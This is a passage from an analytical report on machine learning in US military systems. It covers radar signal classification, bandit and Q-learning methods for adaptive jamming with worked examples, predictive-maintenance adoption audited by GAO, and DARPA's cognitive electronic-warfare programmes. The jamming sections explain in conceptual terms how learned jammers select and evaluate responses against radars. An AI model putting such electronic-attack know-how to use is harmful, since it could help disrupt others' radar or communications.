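A convolutional network, a common design, slides short sets of weights along the I and Q samples. At each position it multiplies the samples by the weights and adds up the results. One set might give a large total wherever the phase jumps suddenly, and another wherever the frequency rises. Later layers combine these totals into patterns that cover more of the pulse. The last layer produces a score s for each type of modulation, and a formula called softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

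pᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … + e^(sₙ))

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. The probabilities always add up to 100% across the signal types in the training data, even when the signal belongs to none of those types.

The other common input is a spectrogram, an image with time along one axis and frequency along the other. To make one, software cuts the pulse into short overlapping windows, calculates the strength of each frequency in each window with a Fourier transform, and places the results side by side. A steady tone appears as a level line and a rising frequency as a slanting one. A network designed for photographs can then classify the image.

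A window of T seconds cannot separate frequencies much closer than 1/T, so a 5-microsecond window blurs together frequencies within about 200 kilohertz of each other. A longer window would separate them but smear changes over time. An ordinary spectrogram also records the strength of each frequency but not its phase, so a jump in phase may leave only a faint break in the line. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Empowered Communication and Radar Modulation Recognition* that networks which read raw samples in sequence may therefore outperform image-based ones when the information lies in the order of phase changes.

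### Why accuracy falls as noise rises

Engineers express the strength of a signal relative to noise in decibels (dB):

signal-to-noise ratio = 10 × log₁₀(signal power / noise power)

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 dB, the signal and the noise have equal power. At +6 dB the signal has about four times the power of the noise, and at −6 dB it has about a quarter.

Suppose two types of pulse differ in whether one sample is +1 or −1, and the receiver adds random noise with a bell-shaped spread. Noise pushes the sample past zero 2.3% of the time at a signal-to-noise ratio of +6 dB, and 31% of the time at −6 dB. Averaging 16 samples that all carry the same value would bring the error back down to 2.3%, by the same square-root rule that helps with gearbox vibration. But if the types differ only in a brief detail, there is little to average. With enough noise, the two types produce nearly the same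 range of samples, and no classifier can tell them apart reliably.

In *AIMC-Spec*, Cocks, Dreo and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on a public set of simulated pulses with 30 types of modulation. They rebuilt five published methods, trained each on pulses at five noise levels and tested it at each level. The most accurate method, LDC-Unet, identified 57% of pulses correctly at −6 dB and 74% at +6 dB. For the 15 types that vary frequency, it identified 81% and 91% at those levels. Types that vary phase were harder to identify, as one would expect from spectrograms.

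Earlier papers reported much higher figures for the same five methods, using private datasets with fewer signal types. The table compares those figures with each method's average over the five noise levels in AIMC-Spec, from −6 to +6 dB.

| Method | Earlier accuracy | Noise level and number of types in the earlier test | Average accuracy on AIMC-Spec (30 types) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LDC-Unet | 91.2% | −10 dB, 12 types | 66.9% |
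| Vision transformer | 92.7% | −16 dB, 6 types | 61.2% |
| LPI-Net | 98.6% | 0 dB, 13 types | 59.7% |
| CDAE-DCNN | over 95% | −9 dB, 12 types | 53.4% |
| STFT-CNN | 96.7% | −6 dB, 6 types | 32.6% |

The comparison is not quite fair to the older methods, because Cocks and colleagues gave all five the same simple kind of spectrogram and some were designed for more elaborate ones. But STFT-CNN was built for much the same kind of spectrogram, and its accuracy at −6 dB still fell from 96.7% to 24.1%. An accuracy figure means little without the number of types, the noise level and the source of the data.

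The signals in AIMC-Spec are easier to identify than those a receiver would pick up near a defended coast, because the only noise in them is the steady random noise that electronics produce. The dataset leaves out reflections from terrain, fading and lost pulses.

Other recent tests also show accuracy falling as signals get weaker relative to noise. Huang and colleagues ran eight networks on three versions of RadioML, a widely used collection of communication signals. The best accuracies were 92%, 93% and 99%, all at +12 dB or better. At 0 dB, the networks confused two signal types whose patterns overlap, and they often mistook one kind of voice broadcast for another because both contained pauses in speech. On RadChar, a set with only five types of radar signal, four networks usually identified fewer than 90% correctly at −12 dB. The survey also cites a study in which about 27% of pulses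 with one phase code were labelled as another at −14 dB. Huang and colleagues say measured data for radar recognition is limited, so most of these figures come from simulations.

Speed matters as well as accuracy. *An Uncertainty-Driven Hybrid Deep Learning Approach for Broad-Coverage RF Modulation Recognition* (2026) pairs two networks and tests them on 14 types of signal. The fast one takes 0.14 milliseconds and was right 65% of the time at −5 dB. The slower one takes 15 milliseconds and was right more than 99% of the time when the signal was strong. The system runs the slower network only when the fast one's answer is uncertain. A set of hand-written rules scored 9.6% at +20 dB, hardly better than the 7% expected from guessing. These rules seem a weak baseline, and their score is poor evidence of how a well-maintained threat library would perform.

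### Choosing a response by trial and error

A learned system can try a response, estimate how well it worked and use the result to choose the next one, whereas a fixed-library system looks up a prepared response. Mathematicians call the learned system's task a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler choosing among several slot machines with unknown odds.

Suppose the system has three responses, A, B and C. From simulations before the mission it starts with estimated success rates of 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40. After each trial it records a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure and updates the estimate for the response it used:

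new estimate = old estimate + step size × (reward − old estimate)

The step size sets how far one result can move the estimate. The table shows three rounds with a step size of 0.2. In the first two, the system uses the response with the highest estimate. In the third, it tries C, chosen at random, to learn more about it.

| Round | Response | Reward | Update | Estimates of A, B and C afterwards |
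|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | 0.60 + 0.2 × (0 − 0.60) = 0.48 | 0.48, 0.50, 0.40 |
| 2 | B | 1 | 0.50 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.50) = 0.60 | 0.48, 0.60, 0.40 |
| 3 | C | 1 | 0.40 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.40) = 0.52 | 0.48, 0.60, 0.52 |

The system now rates B higher than A, based on very little evidence. If A works 70% of the time and B only 30%, A would fail and B succeed in the first two rounds 9% of the time. More trials would correct the mistake, but only if the system sometimes uses a lower-rated response. Researchers call this exploration, and they call using the best-rated response exploitation. In combat, exploration means sometimes using a lower-rated response when a missile may be approaching.

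With a constant step size, older results gradually lose weight. At a step size of 0.2, a result has only about a tenth of its original weight after ten more trials of the same response. This helps when an opponent changes its behaviour, but the estimates never settle completely, because each new result moves them by up to a fifth.

Regret is the total reward a system can expect to lose over its trials because it does not always choose the best response while learning. If response A works 70% of the time and response B 30%, using B ten times instead of A loses four successes on average. In *Jamming Bandits*, Amuru, Tekin and colleagues (2014) designed a method for jamming a radio link and proved that its regret grows more slowly than the number of trials, so the average loss per trial shrinks towards zero. They object to older methods that guarantee the best choice only after an unlimited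 number of trials, since a jammer may not get many.

The number of possible responses makes this worse. A single transceiver can have more than 1,000 controllable settings, according to *Cognitive RF Systems*, a webinar by Haigh (2026), who co-wrote a textbook on cognitive electronic warfare. Just ten settings with ten values each allow ten billion combinations, and trying each one once, at 1,000 a second, would take almost four months.

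A practical system therefore has to learn about responses it has not tried. Amuru and colleagues proved that, in the situations they modelled, small changes in settings such as power cause only small changes in the results, so one trial helps predict the results of similar settings. *Linear Jamming Bandits* (2022) describes each response by a few features and estimates a weight for each feature, so a trial of one response updates the estimates for all others that share its features. Both methods fail when the opponent reacts very differently to two responses that are similar in the model.

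### When a response changes the opponent's next move

The bandit method assumes that the system's choice of response does not affect the situations it faces later. This assumption fails against a modern radar, which may search the sky, switch to tracking when it finds a target, and go back to searching or take countermeasures when jamming makes it lose the target. Reinforcement learning handles this by learning the value of each response in each state, including the rewards likely to follow.

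A common version, Q-learning, stores an estimate Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s. If the action brings a reward R and the radar moves to state s′, the update is:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [R + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The step size is α, as before. The term max Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best action in the new state, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count.

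Suppose a radar is tracking an aircraft. Response A brings an immediate reward of 1 but switches the radar to a mode that is hard to jam, where the best action is worth only 1. Response B brings an immediate reward of 0.5 but makes the radar return to searching, where the best action is worth 4. With γ at 0.9, A is worth 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 and B is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.1. A bandit algorithm would choose A because it compares only immediate rewards. If the old estimate for B was 2 and the step size is 0.2, the new estimate after one such trial is 2 + 0.2 × (4.1 − 2) = 2.42. The learner needs several more trials to bring its estimate close to 4.1.

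*Jamming Strategy Optimization through Dual Q-Learning Model against Adaptive Radar* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) splits the choice of response between two linked learners. One chooses a general kind of jamming for the radar's current mode, and the other adjusts the details from pulse to pulse. The system explores often at first and less as it gains experience. In simulation, it raised the average strength of the jamming relative to the radar's echo by 4% and learned in 35% less time than ordinary Q-learning. The faster learning matters more than the added strength, because a jammer that learns too late can't protect the aircraft.

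Reinforcement learning needs more trials than a bandit algorithm because it has to estimate a value for every combination of state and response. The extra trials are worthwhile only if the responses change what happens next. *Evaluation of a Hybrid Neural–Polynomial Deep Q-Network for Switching-Aware Spectrum Selection* studies a radar that chooses channels while recorded interference plays back. The radar's choices don't affect the recording, so the study treats reinforcement learning as a choice that must be justified against simpler methods.

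Sometimes the opponent also learns. *From Simulation to Semi-Physical Validation* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets a learning radar against a learning jammer and lets each improve by playing against the other. Each choice by the radar changes what the jammer intercepts, and the jammer's response changes the echo the radar uses to make its next choice. Unlike in repeated trials against a fixed opponent, an estimate that was right an hour ago may now be wrong because the opponent has learned since then.

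Part of the opponent's state is also hidden. *How to Combat Reactive and Dynamic Jamming Attacks with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies a radio transmitter under attack from a jammer. The jammer listens for transmissions, and the power level that triggers it depends on whether it jammed a moment earlier. The transmitter cannot observe that level, so it has to learn from whether jamming follows its own choices. A jammer facing a radar also cannot observe part of its opponent's state, and its reward poses a further difficulty.

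### How a jammer infers whether it succeeded

Jamming takes effect inside a distant receiver and on its operator's screen, and Liu and colleagues say the resulting drop in the radar's detection probability is "hard to be known from the jamming side". The updates above need a reward after every trial, so the jammer has to build one from what it can receive, mainly the radar's later transmissions. DARPA's programme likewise aimed to assess its responses using threat behaviour observable "over-the-air".

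An observable sign that a learning system treats as success is a proxy reward. Liu and colleagues build theirs from a list of measurements, such as pulse length, bandwidth and how long the radar's beam stays on the target. If u₁, u₂ and so on are the values before jamming and v₁, v₂ and so on the values after it, the size of the change is:

d = √[w₁(v₁ − u₁)² + w₂(v₂ − u₂)² + …]

The weights w set how much each measurement counts, and the software revises them as data arrive. Suppose two measurements, each on a scale from 0 to 1, have weights of 0.5. If one rises from 0.2 to 0.8 and the other does not change, d is 0.42. The sign of the overall change determines whether it counts for or against the response. The method assumes that a radar impaired by jamming will change its mode or take countermeasures, and that a larger change means more effective jamming.

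A radar may change its mode for reasons unrelated to the jamming, though. Suppose a response works half the time. When it works, the radar returns to searching in 80% of cases. When it fails, the radar still returns to searching in 20% of cases, perhaps because its operator has lost interest in the target. A return to searching then means an 80% chance that the jamming worked. If the operator changes mode more freely, so that the radar returns to searching in 60% of the failures, that chance falls to 57%. The system would then receive the proxy reward in 70% of trials, although the response still works in only half of them.

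Communications sometimes offer a better sign of whether jamming is working. Many radio links send a short acknowledgement when a message arrives intact and a different reply when it does not. Amuru and colleagues' jammer estimates the error rate from these replies. They show directly whether messages arrived intact, but the jammer has to be able to detect and recognise them, and a radar sends nothing comparable.

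The problem can disappear in a laboratory, where researchers can control both the jammer and the radar. Xie and colleagues reward their jammer with the negative of the radar's own detection probability, which a jammer on an aircraft could not read. Their platform uses real signals and hardware, so it is more realistic than a pure simulation in other respects, but a jammer that learns well there has had better information than it would get in combat.

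A fixed-library system does not need a reward, because it does not learn from its results. Its crew or analysts may still want to know whether a response worked, and they have the same difficulty finding out. In a learned system, a wrong inference about this also changes the next response. Haigh puts the comparison between expected and observed effects at the centre of what she calls the cognition loop, which the system uses to make its next decision.

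### Models that stay frozen and models that learn in flight

Engineers set a frozen model's weights before the mission, and nothing that happens in flight changes them. The model can still respond to an unfamiliar signal, because a neural network gives some answer to any input. The same samples always produce the same answer, and engineers can test the exact model that will fly. If the model misclassifies a new radar on the first pass, it will repeat the mistake on later passes.

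Haigh considers a system cognitive if its model can learn in flight and so change its answer. By that standard, a receiver with a frozen neural classifier uses machine learning but is not yet cognitive. Haigh describes a range of designs between a simple lookup table and a fully cognitive system, and recommends moving along it in small steps.

Large neural networks are bad at learning in flight because they usually need many examples of each new type of signal. Haigh warns that rare radar modes "may be lethal before we have multiple observations". She proposes training a large network before the mission, freezing most of it, and retraining only the last layer, or a small separate model, in the air.

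Agnihotri and Kaur's network for sorting pulses has about 836,000 adjustable weights, but training only a last layer that assigned its 128 outputs to 30 types would mean adjusting fewer than 4,000. An even simpler method would store the 128 numbers that the frozen network produces for the first pulse of a new radar, then label later pulses as the same radar if their numbers are close enough.

Freezing the earlier layers also limits what the system can learn. These layers extract the features that were useful for the training signals and may discard the one feature that distinguishes a new radar. Retraining the last layer cannot recover that feature. The single example also comes without a label, so the system can record that it has received these pulses before, but not that they come from a missile battery.

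Engineers might freeze an aircraft's classifier but let its estimates for responses A, B and C change with every trial. Two aircraft that took off with identical software could then land with different estimates because they had met different radars, or because one had wrongly recorded a radar's change of mode as a success. Testing the software before take-off would not cover either set of estimates. Haigh therefore argues that testers must validate the learning process rather than the model it has produced so far.

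## Who uses these systems, and what have they achieved?

The US Defense Department told its armed services in 2002 to develop predictive maintenance. In 2007 it ordered each service to name one office to lead the work, fund it, and begin wherever feasible and worthwhile. GAO reported in December 2022 that the Army, Marine Corps, Navy and Air Force all had pilot projects, but that none regularly replaced parts based on forecasts. The auditors relied on documents, interviews and visits to units. They left out the F-35 fighter, uncrewed systems and weapons that the services were still acquiring.

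### Two decades of limited adoption

Aircraft are furthest ahead, partly because sensors for some of them have existed since 2002. The Army began fitting sensors to the Apache in 2005 and has since equipped all its Apaches and UH-60 Black Hawks. By February 2022, at least 65% of its CH-47 Chinook transport helicopters had them. But maintainers did not regularly use the readings to postpone scheduled work or replace parts on any Army aircraft, and some Army officials still considered the approach somewhat experimental.

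By 2022, the US military had barely started using predictive maintenance on ships and ground vehicles. The Marine Corps began in 2020 with ten each of two types of vehicle and planned to equip up to 300 vehicles in fiscal year 2022. The Navy also began in 2020, with one destroyer, USS *Mason*. In June 2022, the *Mason* was still the only ship on which the Navy had tested how a crew responded to predictions. The Air Force had begun in 2016 and was extending predictive maintenance a few components at a time on aircraft such as the KC-135 tanker.

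Officials gave GAO several reasons for the slow progress, few of which concern the quality of the algorithms. Three Army offices shared the lead, but none had enough authority or staff to coordinate the rest, and Army officials called the effort fragmented. The Army also had too few portable computers to collect data from its vehicles and aircraft. When GAO visited the Air Force, it had no additional spare parts to support predictive maintenance on the KC-135.

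The services also base the number of maintainers on the hours of maintenance, so a unit that saves hours could in principle lose maintainers. Temporary exemptions let units spend the saved hours on their backlogs instead. Maintainers at one base told the auditors that recording predictive work separately took time away from more urgent jobs.

### The successes that the services reported

The best-known case is the Apache gearbox warning. The Army credits predictive maintenance with avoiding four serious accidents in all, meaning accidents that destroy an aircraft, kill or permanently disable someone, or do at least $2 million of damage. GAO collected the other results below from officials and service documents.

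| Equipment | Reported result | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Army UH-60 Black Hawk | $215 million avoided; 5,324 maintenance hours moved to other work | Six years |
| Army CH-47 Chinook | $24 million avoided; 6,237 maintenance hours moved to other work | Not given |
| About 2,500 Army wheeled vehicles | $24 million avoided | Six years |
| Navy and Marine Corps H-1 helicopters | About 29 emergency landings avoided | From fiscal year 2016 |
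| H-1 helicopters, through changed maintenance intervals | $100 million avoided | Five fiscal years |
| About 400 Navy F/A-18-family aircraft | About 80% fewer physiological episodes; $110 million avoided | From 2019 |
| Marine Corps amphibious assault vehicles | 32% less downtime; 69% fewer maintenance hours | 18 months |
| Eight Air Force C-5 cargo aircraft | 84 hours of unscheduled maintenance and $1.2 million avoided | Under two years |
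| Ten Air Force B-1 bombers | $5 million avoided | Two years |

A cost avoidance is money that a service estimates it would otherwise have spent. The sums in the table add up to about $480 million over periods of up to six years. The Defense Department spends that much maintaining its weapons in about two days, so even if every figure is right, the pilot programs had not yet made much difference to total maintenance spending.

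Some of the figures are hard to interpret. The Black Hawk saving works out at about $40,000 for each maintenance hour moved to other work, so almost all of it must come from something other than labour, such as parts or avoided accidents. The Army says separately that its spending on Black Hawk parts fell by 16%. One Army truck company in Hawaii saved 6,100 hours in a single year, more than the whole Black Hawk effort saved in six years, by adjusting the schedule for routine tasks such as oil changes.

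The wheeled-vehicle saving comes to about $1,600 per vehicle per year. This is believable because trucking companies report saving $2,000 to $12,500 per truck per year, though those figures come from the industry itself.

These successes are also weak evidence for machine learning in particular, since predictive maintenance does not require it. GAO's account of the Apache warning attributes it to sensors and does not mention a learned model. A fixed vibration limit might have triggered the same warning about the gearbox.

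### Why the cause remains unproven

Officials had to estimate what would have happened without the warnings. On the H-1, mechanics found that the bearings they replaced were contaminated or cracked, but nobody could observe whether those bearings would have forced emergency landings if left in place. Suppose mechanics found 40 damaged bearings. From the same inspections, engineers would report 28 landings avoided if they assumed that seven in ten of the bearings would have forced a landing, and eight if they assumed two in ten.

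The Navy could measure its F/A-18 result by counting physiological episodes, rather than by estimating how many failures it had prevented. In these episodes, a pilot's performance drops in flight because of too little oxygen, a loss of cabin pressure or a similar problem. Episodes across the F/A-18 family rose from 13 in fiscal year 2010 to 165 in fiscal year 2017. In 2019 the Navy introduced a predictive tool, the Hornet Health Assessment and Readiness Tool, and it says episodes then fell by about 80%. If it measured that fall from the 2017 figure, about 33 episodes a year remained, more than twice the 2010 number.

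A drop of that size probably reflects a real improvement, but the tool may not have caused all of it. The Navy hurried the tool into use because crashes linked to the episodes were increasing, and a service in that position is likely to try several remedies at once. Comparing squadrons that used the tool with similar squadrons that did not would help isolate its effect. If, for example, episodes fell from 50 to 10 per 100,000 flying hours in the first group and from 50 to 20 in the second, the tool could account for only 10 of the 40 fewer episodes.

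None of the services had set up this kind of measurement. They mostly judged predictive maintenance by figures they already kept, such as how long repairs take and what share of aircraft can fly a mission. Those figures also change with staffing, the supply of spare parts and the age of the fleet. A correct warning can make them worse for a while if it grounds an aircraft when the spare part it needs is unavailable. Army officials told GAO that they could vouch for the benefits but lacked the measures and historical data to show that predictive maintenance had caused them.

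The Navy had gone further and set targets for the shares of reactive and predictive maintenance. On the F/A-18, it planned to cut reactive work from 40% of the total in fiscal year 2021 to 20% in 2025, and to raise predictive work from 21% to 47%. On its *Arleigh Burke* destroyers, it planned to cut reactive work from 55% to 38% and raise predictive work from zero to 24%.

Bad predictions can also bring a squadron closer to such targets. Suppose an F/A-18 squadron does 100 jobs, of which 40 are reactive, 39 preventive and 21 predictive. If a faulty model produces 30 false alarms and mechanics act on all of them, the squadron does 130 jobs and the reactive share falls from 40% to 31%, although the model has prevented no failures. Measuring unscheduled maintenance hours per flying hour would avoid this error, because the unscheduled hours would stay the same.

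Commercial operators offer a more direct measure. One airline told GAO that more than 95% of its maintenance prompts were valid. This figure is the airline's own and excludes failures that produced no prompt, but an auditor could check it against the parts mechanics removed.

### What the services have done since the audit

GAO made four recommendations to each service: put one office in charge, write an implementation plan, set measurable goals, and monitor the results. By January 2026, the latest date in GAO's updates, the services had carried out nine of the 16.

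| Service | One office in charge | Implementation plan | Measures and goals | Monitoring of results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army | Done | Done | Open | Open |
| Marine Corps | Done | Open | Open | Open |
| Navy | Done | Done | Done | Done |
| Air Force | Done | Done | Open | Open |

Every service has reorganised, and three have written plans, but only the Navy has satisfied GAO that it measures whether the predictions help. The Navy now evaluates selected major weapon systems by scheduled and unscheduled maintenance hours per flying hour and by the average time between failures. It issued guidance on annual reporting in April 2025 and has built a dashboard for the figures. GAO confirms in its update that the dashboard exists but gives no results from it.

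The Army expects to develop its measures in 2027, around the time it expects its first predictive maintenance programmes to move from experiments to established acquisition programmes. The Air Force promised its measures by December 2025 and its monitoring procedures by June 2026, but had sent GAO no update by January. The Marine Corps has the most left to do, though it relies on the Navy for aircraft measures. The Navy Department only partly agreed that the Marine Corps needed a comprehensive plan, pointing out that not every weapon system is suited to prediction.

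### PANDA and other Air Force tools

The Air Force's main tool is the Predictive Analytics and Decision Assistant, or PANDA. The service's Rapid Sustainment Office developed it with the company C3 AI. DefenseScoop (2023) reported in May of that year that the Air Force had made PANDA its system of record, or authoritative source of information, for predictive maintenance. Units should therefore use PANDA, but the designation is not evidence of its accuracy.

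PANDA makes predictions in two ways, according to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *PANDA* page. It applies machine learning to the history of component failures, as survival analysis does with the ages at which parts fail, and to data from aircraft sensors, to find parts whose performance is getting worse. The Air Force has therefore officially stated that PANDA uses learned models, but it is unclear from GAO's examples whether the Army and Navy systems do.

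There is less evidence of results. In *Rapid Sustainment Office's Condition Based Maintenance Plus artificial intelligence toolkit*, an announcement from the office that runs PANDA, Hardin says that maintainers of 16 types of aircraft use the system and that it "routinely generates over 30,000" recommendations and alerts. Hardin doesn't say over what period PANDA produces that many or how many of them mechanics confirmed, so the figure doesn't show how often PANDA is right.

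The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center adds that the programme saves thousands of maintenance hours a year. If the programme issued all 30,000 alerts in one year and saved 9,000 hours, the average saving would be 18 minutes per alert. That could still be worthwhile, particularly if a few alerts prevented serious failures and the rest took little effort to check. The center also says its approach "eliminates unplanned operational disruptions", but no forecast can eliminate them all, because every model misses some failures.

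The largest figure comes from the supplier, C3 AI, whose chief technology officer said in a press release that the system had the potential to increase aircraft availability by up to 25%. For a fleet that is available 60% of the time, that could mean a rise to 75% or 85%, depending on whether he meant 25 percent or 25 percentage points. The figure is the company's estimate of what might happen, and it is consistent with no improvement at all.

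Air Force officials were more cautious in the summer of 2026, when they called most of the service's AI sustainment work experimental, although some programmes were already using predictive maintenance, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force explores AI tools to predict aircraft failures, strengthen sustainment*. Brigadier General William Ottati, who oversees transport and tanker aircraft, said the service had its "foot in the pool" but needed to jump in deeper. These remarks are hard to reconcile with the announcement that PANDA had spread to 16 aircraft types three years earlier. The officials may have been thinking mainly of newer AI products, or many units may receive PANDA's alerts without routinely acting on them.

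The officials also said the Air Force is experimenting with tools to identify which parts are most likely to ground an F-16 fighter, and that it plans to introduce AI-enabled maintenance for the B-52 bomber within a year. The B-52 has decades of maintenance records, but Colonel Timothy Spaulding, who is responsible for bombers, warned that turning them into reliable predictions was "super easy to say and very difficult to do in practice". Ottati said he asks suppliers where their data come from and how their products handle bad records.

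Predictive maintenance seems to be further along for engines. The Air Force already uses reliability software for engines on the T-38 trainer and C-130 transport, and planned to extend it to the F100 fighter engine. This appears to be the software described in Airforce Technology's October 2026 report, *StandardAero wins USAF predictive maintenance deal for F100-220 engines*. StandardAero, an engine maintenance company, says its Maintenance Insight software now supports five engine types, including the version of the F100 that powers more than 175 F-15s. The software uses reliability models to forecast maintenance, and the report lists AI and machine learning among the software's technologies. The company says the software can reduce costs and keep engines on the aircraft for longer. Buying it for a fifth engine type suggests that the Air Force found it useful on the earlier ones, but the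 report does not compare its forecasts with actual failures.

### The Marine Corps and its 90% benchmark

The Marine Corps has good reason to want better maintenance. In April 2026, Lieutenant General William Swan, its head of aviation, said that on average 62% to 64% of its aircraft were able to carry out a mission. The *2026 Marine Corps Aviation Plan* (U.S. Marine Corps, 2026) names predictive maintenance among its main uses of AI. The plan also called the service's AI effort for aviation sustainment "isolated and underfunded", but officials said this was no longer true by April.

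DefenseScoop's *Marine Corps prototyping AI tools for aviation supply, predictive maintenance* (2026) reports that the Marine Corps started cataloguing repair parts and consumables for the F-35 in 2022, because much of the existing data sat in separate systems where nobody could use it. By April 2026 it had logged every consumable, used prototype tools to assemble two trial packages of parts, and begun collecting data on the KC-130J tanker. It planned to give a unit at Yuma, Arizona, the Maintenance Assessment Tool that summer, to predict failures from the parts' reliability and the aircraft's expected operating conditions.

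Swan said that he wanted to know when parts would break "to a probability", and that "90% or so" would be good enough. Later reports turned this into a benchmark of nearly 90% accuracy. The service was still building its algorithms when Swan, a general, gave the figure as his idea of what would be useful, and he did not say what it would measure. He might have meant the share of warnings that prove correct, the share of failures that get a warning, or the chance of failure at which mechanics should replace a part. If he meant the last, a gearbox would stay in the aircraft until it was almost certain to break. Even a properly measured accuracy figure can mislead when failures are rare.

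Gazzetta.gr's Greek news report *Οι Αμερικανοί πεζοναύτες επιστρατεύουν την AI* says that in October 2026 the Marine Corps chose a US company, SteerBridge Strategies, to help develop its predictive tools. According to the report, the cost, final terms and schedule had not been announced, and 90% is not a confirmed result for the system. It also describes the Arizona test as planned, although the tool was due there in the summer. Madata.gr published the same account and credited Gazzetta.gr, so without an announcement from the Marine Corps, the choice of company rests on a single press report.

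Later that month, Seck (2026), in *Marine Corps Osprey squadrons get AI tool to boost readiness rates*, reported a new tool for squadrons that fly the MV-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors. Lawmakers had questioned the Marine Corps earlier in the year about the Osprey's falling readiness. If readiness recovers, it will be hard to tell how much the tool contributed, as with the Navy's F/A-18, because a fleet under that much scrutiny is likely to get more spares and attention as well as new software. As of January, GAO was still waiting for the service's plan, measures and monitoring procedures.

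### Tests in laboratories and on old records

A Navy laboratory in Philadelphia has been testing learned models on high-pressure air compressors, which submarines need for several functions. Real failures are rare, so the engineers built a test rig and created known faults in it, including simulated air leaks, blocked inlets and cooling-water problems. Their models reduced thousands of vibration features to ten indicators that, according to one of the engineers in DVIDS's *NSWCPD Applies AI and Machine Learning to Predictive Machinery Health*, "reliably flag common faults".

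Because the engineers caused each fault, they know the machine's true condition in every recording, which PANDA's published figures lack. But partly blocking an inlet creates a clean, sudden fault, while a compressor at sea may develop several small ones over months. The laboratory calls the project exploratory and has not used the model operationally. Submerged submarines have too little bandwidth to send full vibration recordings ashore, so a working version would have to run on small computers next to the machine and send only the most important findings.

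The outcomes were also known in Zhang and colleagues' study of A-10C spare parts, which tested learned models on past demand. Similar work outside the United States includes the Dutch centre NLR's research on aircraft component failures and Almeida's forecasts for the Brazilian Air Force's T-27. Good results on old records do not establish that a squadron has used the predictions to keep more aircraft flying.

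### DARPA's programmes for unfamiliar radios and radars

Public sources on electronic warfare mainly describe goals rather than results. In 2010, DARPA sought proposals for Behavioral Learning for Adaptive Electronic Warfare (BLADE), which targeted radio communications. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA pursues electronic warfare machine learning technology* describes a network of jammers that would learn in the field to jam new radio threats. At the time, laboratory technicians had to study each new threat and develop a countermeasure. These threats included mobile phones used to set off roadside bombs.

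The programme's aims cover most of the steps in a cognitive system. DARPA's *BLADE* page lists detecting and characterising a new radio threat, creating a countermeasure, and judging the damage by the changes the jammer can observe over the air. That last step requires the kind of proxy reward described earlier. DARPA marks the programme as complete, but the page describes only what BLADE was meant to achieve and includes no test results.

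Adaptive Radar Countermeasures (ARC) followed two years later. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA issues solicitation for EW program to counter digitally programmable adaptive radar* (2012) dates the call for proposals to July 2012. ARC's target was harder because a radar sends no acknowledgements for a jammer to use. DARPA wanted ARC to work against both unfamiliar radars and radars that adapt their own transmissions.

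The defence contractor BAE Systems worked on ARC and later received a contract for its third phase. The company says in *DARPA extends cognitive electronic warfare development contract* that its technology uses machine learning, and that the new phase would include finishing the algorithms, advanced readiness testing and steps towards putting the technology on aircraft such as fifth-generation fighters. DARPA presumably saw progress in the first two phases, since it funded a third. But the statement describes planned work, and does not report that any fighter carried the system or that the system learned to jam a previously unknown radar.

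AFCEA's *Smarter AI for Electronic Warfare*, an article from a US association for military communications and electronics, says that researchers were testing cognitive systems that could counter an adversary without preprogramming "within the next decade". It describes ARC and BLADE as two of three closely related DARPA programmes. Reported tests are better evidence than a statement of aims, but the article gives outsiders no way to judge how the systems performed.

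### From research programmes to combat

Vedula and colleagues still treated cognitive electronic warfare as a future goal in 2023, more than ten years after DARPA began ARC. They carried out four linked case studies of the technologies an aircraft would need to reprogram itself in flight, and urged the Air Force to start speeding up and combining those technologies immediately. Their advice suggests that the service did not yet have a mature system in general use, although a published study might not discuss a secret one.

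Much of what Vedula and colleagues recommend would be useful even without machine learning. They want more powerful computers on board, better ways of collecting and sharing data, and software built from small, separately packaged programs, so that engineers could replace the part that identifies signals without reinstalling everything around it. They also want the Air Force to send updated threat data to aircraft during a mission. An aircraft that receives a new entry for its threat library by radio could then respond to a radar that was unknown at take-off, with analysts on the ground having done all the learning. They expect the existing organisation for updating these libraries to keep an important role.

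When an official announces that an aircraft has adapted to a new threat, it could mean that the aircraft received a new library entry, that its frozen classifier recognised a signal similar to its training examples, or that its software changed its response after detecting that the first one had failed. Only the last would show learning in flight. To demonstrate it, testers would have to present a signal absent from both the library and the training data, record how the response changed between attempts, and measure the effect at the target radar. They would also have to repeat the test with learning switched off, to check whether the first response would have worked just as well.

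Combat reports are even harder to interpret. According to press accounts that officials have not confirmed, US jammers acted on Iranian radars without human permission during the 2026 Iran war. Even if these accounts are accurate, they don't show that the jammers learned anything, because a jammer with a fixed library also responds without waiting for a person to approve each choice.

### How the evidence compares

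The table distinguishes between evidence that a system learns and evidence that it helps. "Demonstrated" means researchers have published a test with known outcomes. "Officially stated" means the responsible service or agency says so, and "claimed" means a company says so.

| System | Evidence of learning | Evidence of benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Army and Navy aircraft monitoring in GAO's audit | Not established by the reported successes | Officially stated; cause unproven |
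| Air Force PANDA | Officially stated | Officially stated in general terms; 25% availability gain only claimed |
| StandardAero's engine software | Claimed | Claimed |
| Marine Corps Maintenance Assessment Tool | Officially stated as a plan | None published |
| Navy compressor model | Officially stated, from laboratory tests | None yet; not in operational use |
| Zhang and colleagues' A-10C models | Demonstrated on past records | Better forecasts, but no test in a deployed unit |
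| DARPA's BLADE | Officially stated as an aim | None published |
| DARPA's ARC | Officially stated as an aim; claimed by BAE Systems | None published |
| US jammers in the Iran war | Unverified press accounts | Unverified |

The evidence for predictive maintenance is better than for cognitive electronic warfare, mainly because outsiders have been able to examine it. GAO could visit squadrons, ask for figures and report that most services had no way of measuring success. It then checked for more than three years whether they had acted. The findings are unflattering, but readers can tell what is known. No comparable public audit supports the claims for ARC or BLADE.

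The open literature describes jammers that learn, including those of Liu and colleagues and Xie and colleagues. Their results in simulation and the laboratory give some support to DARPA's aims, but they cannot show that any air force has a jammer that learns over enemy territory.

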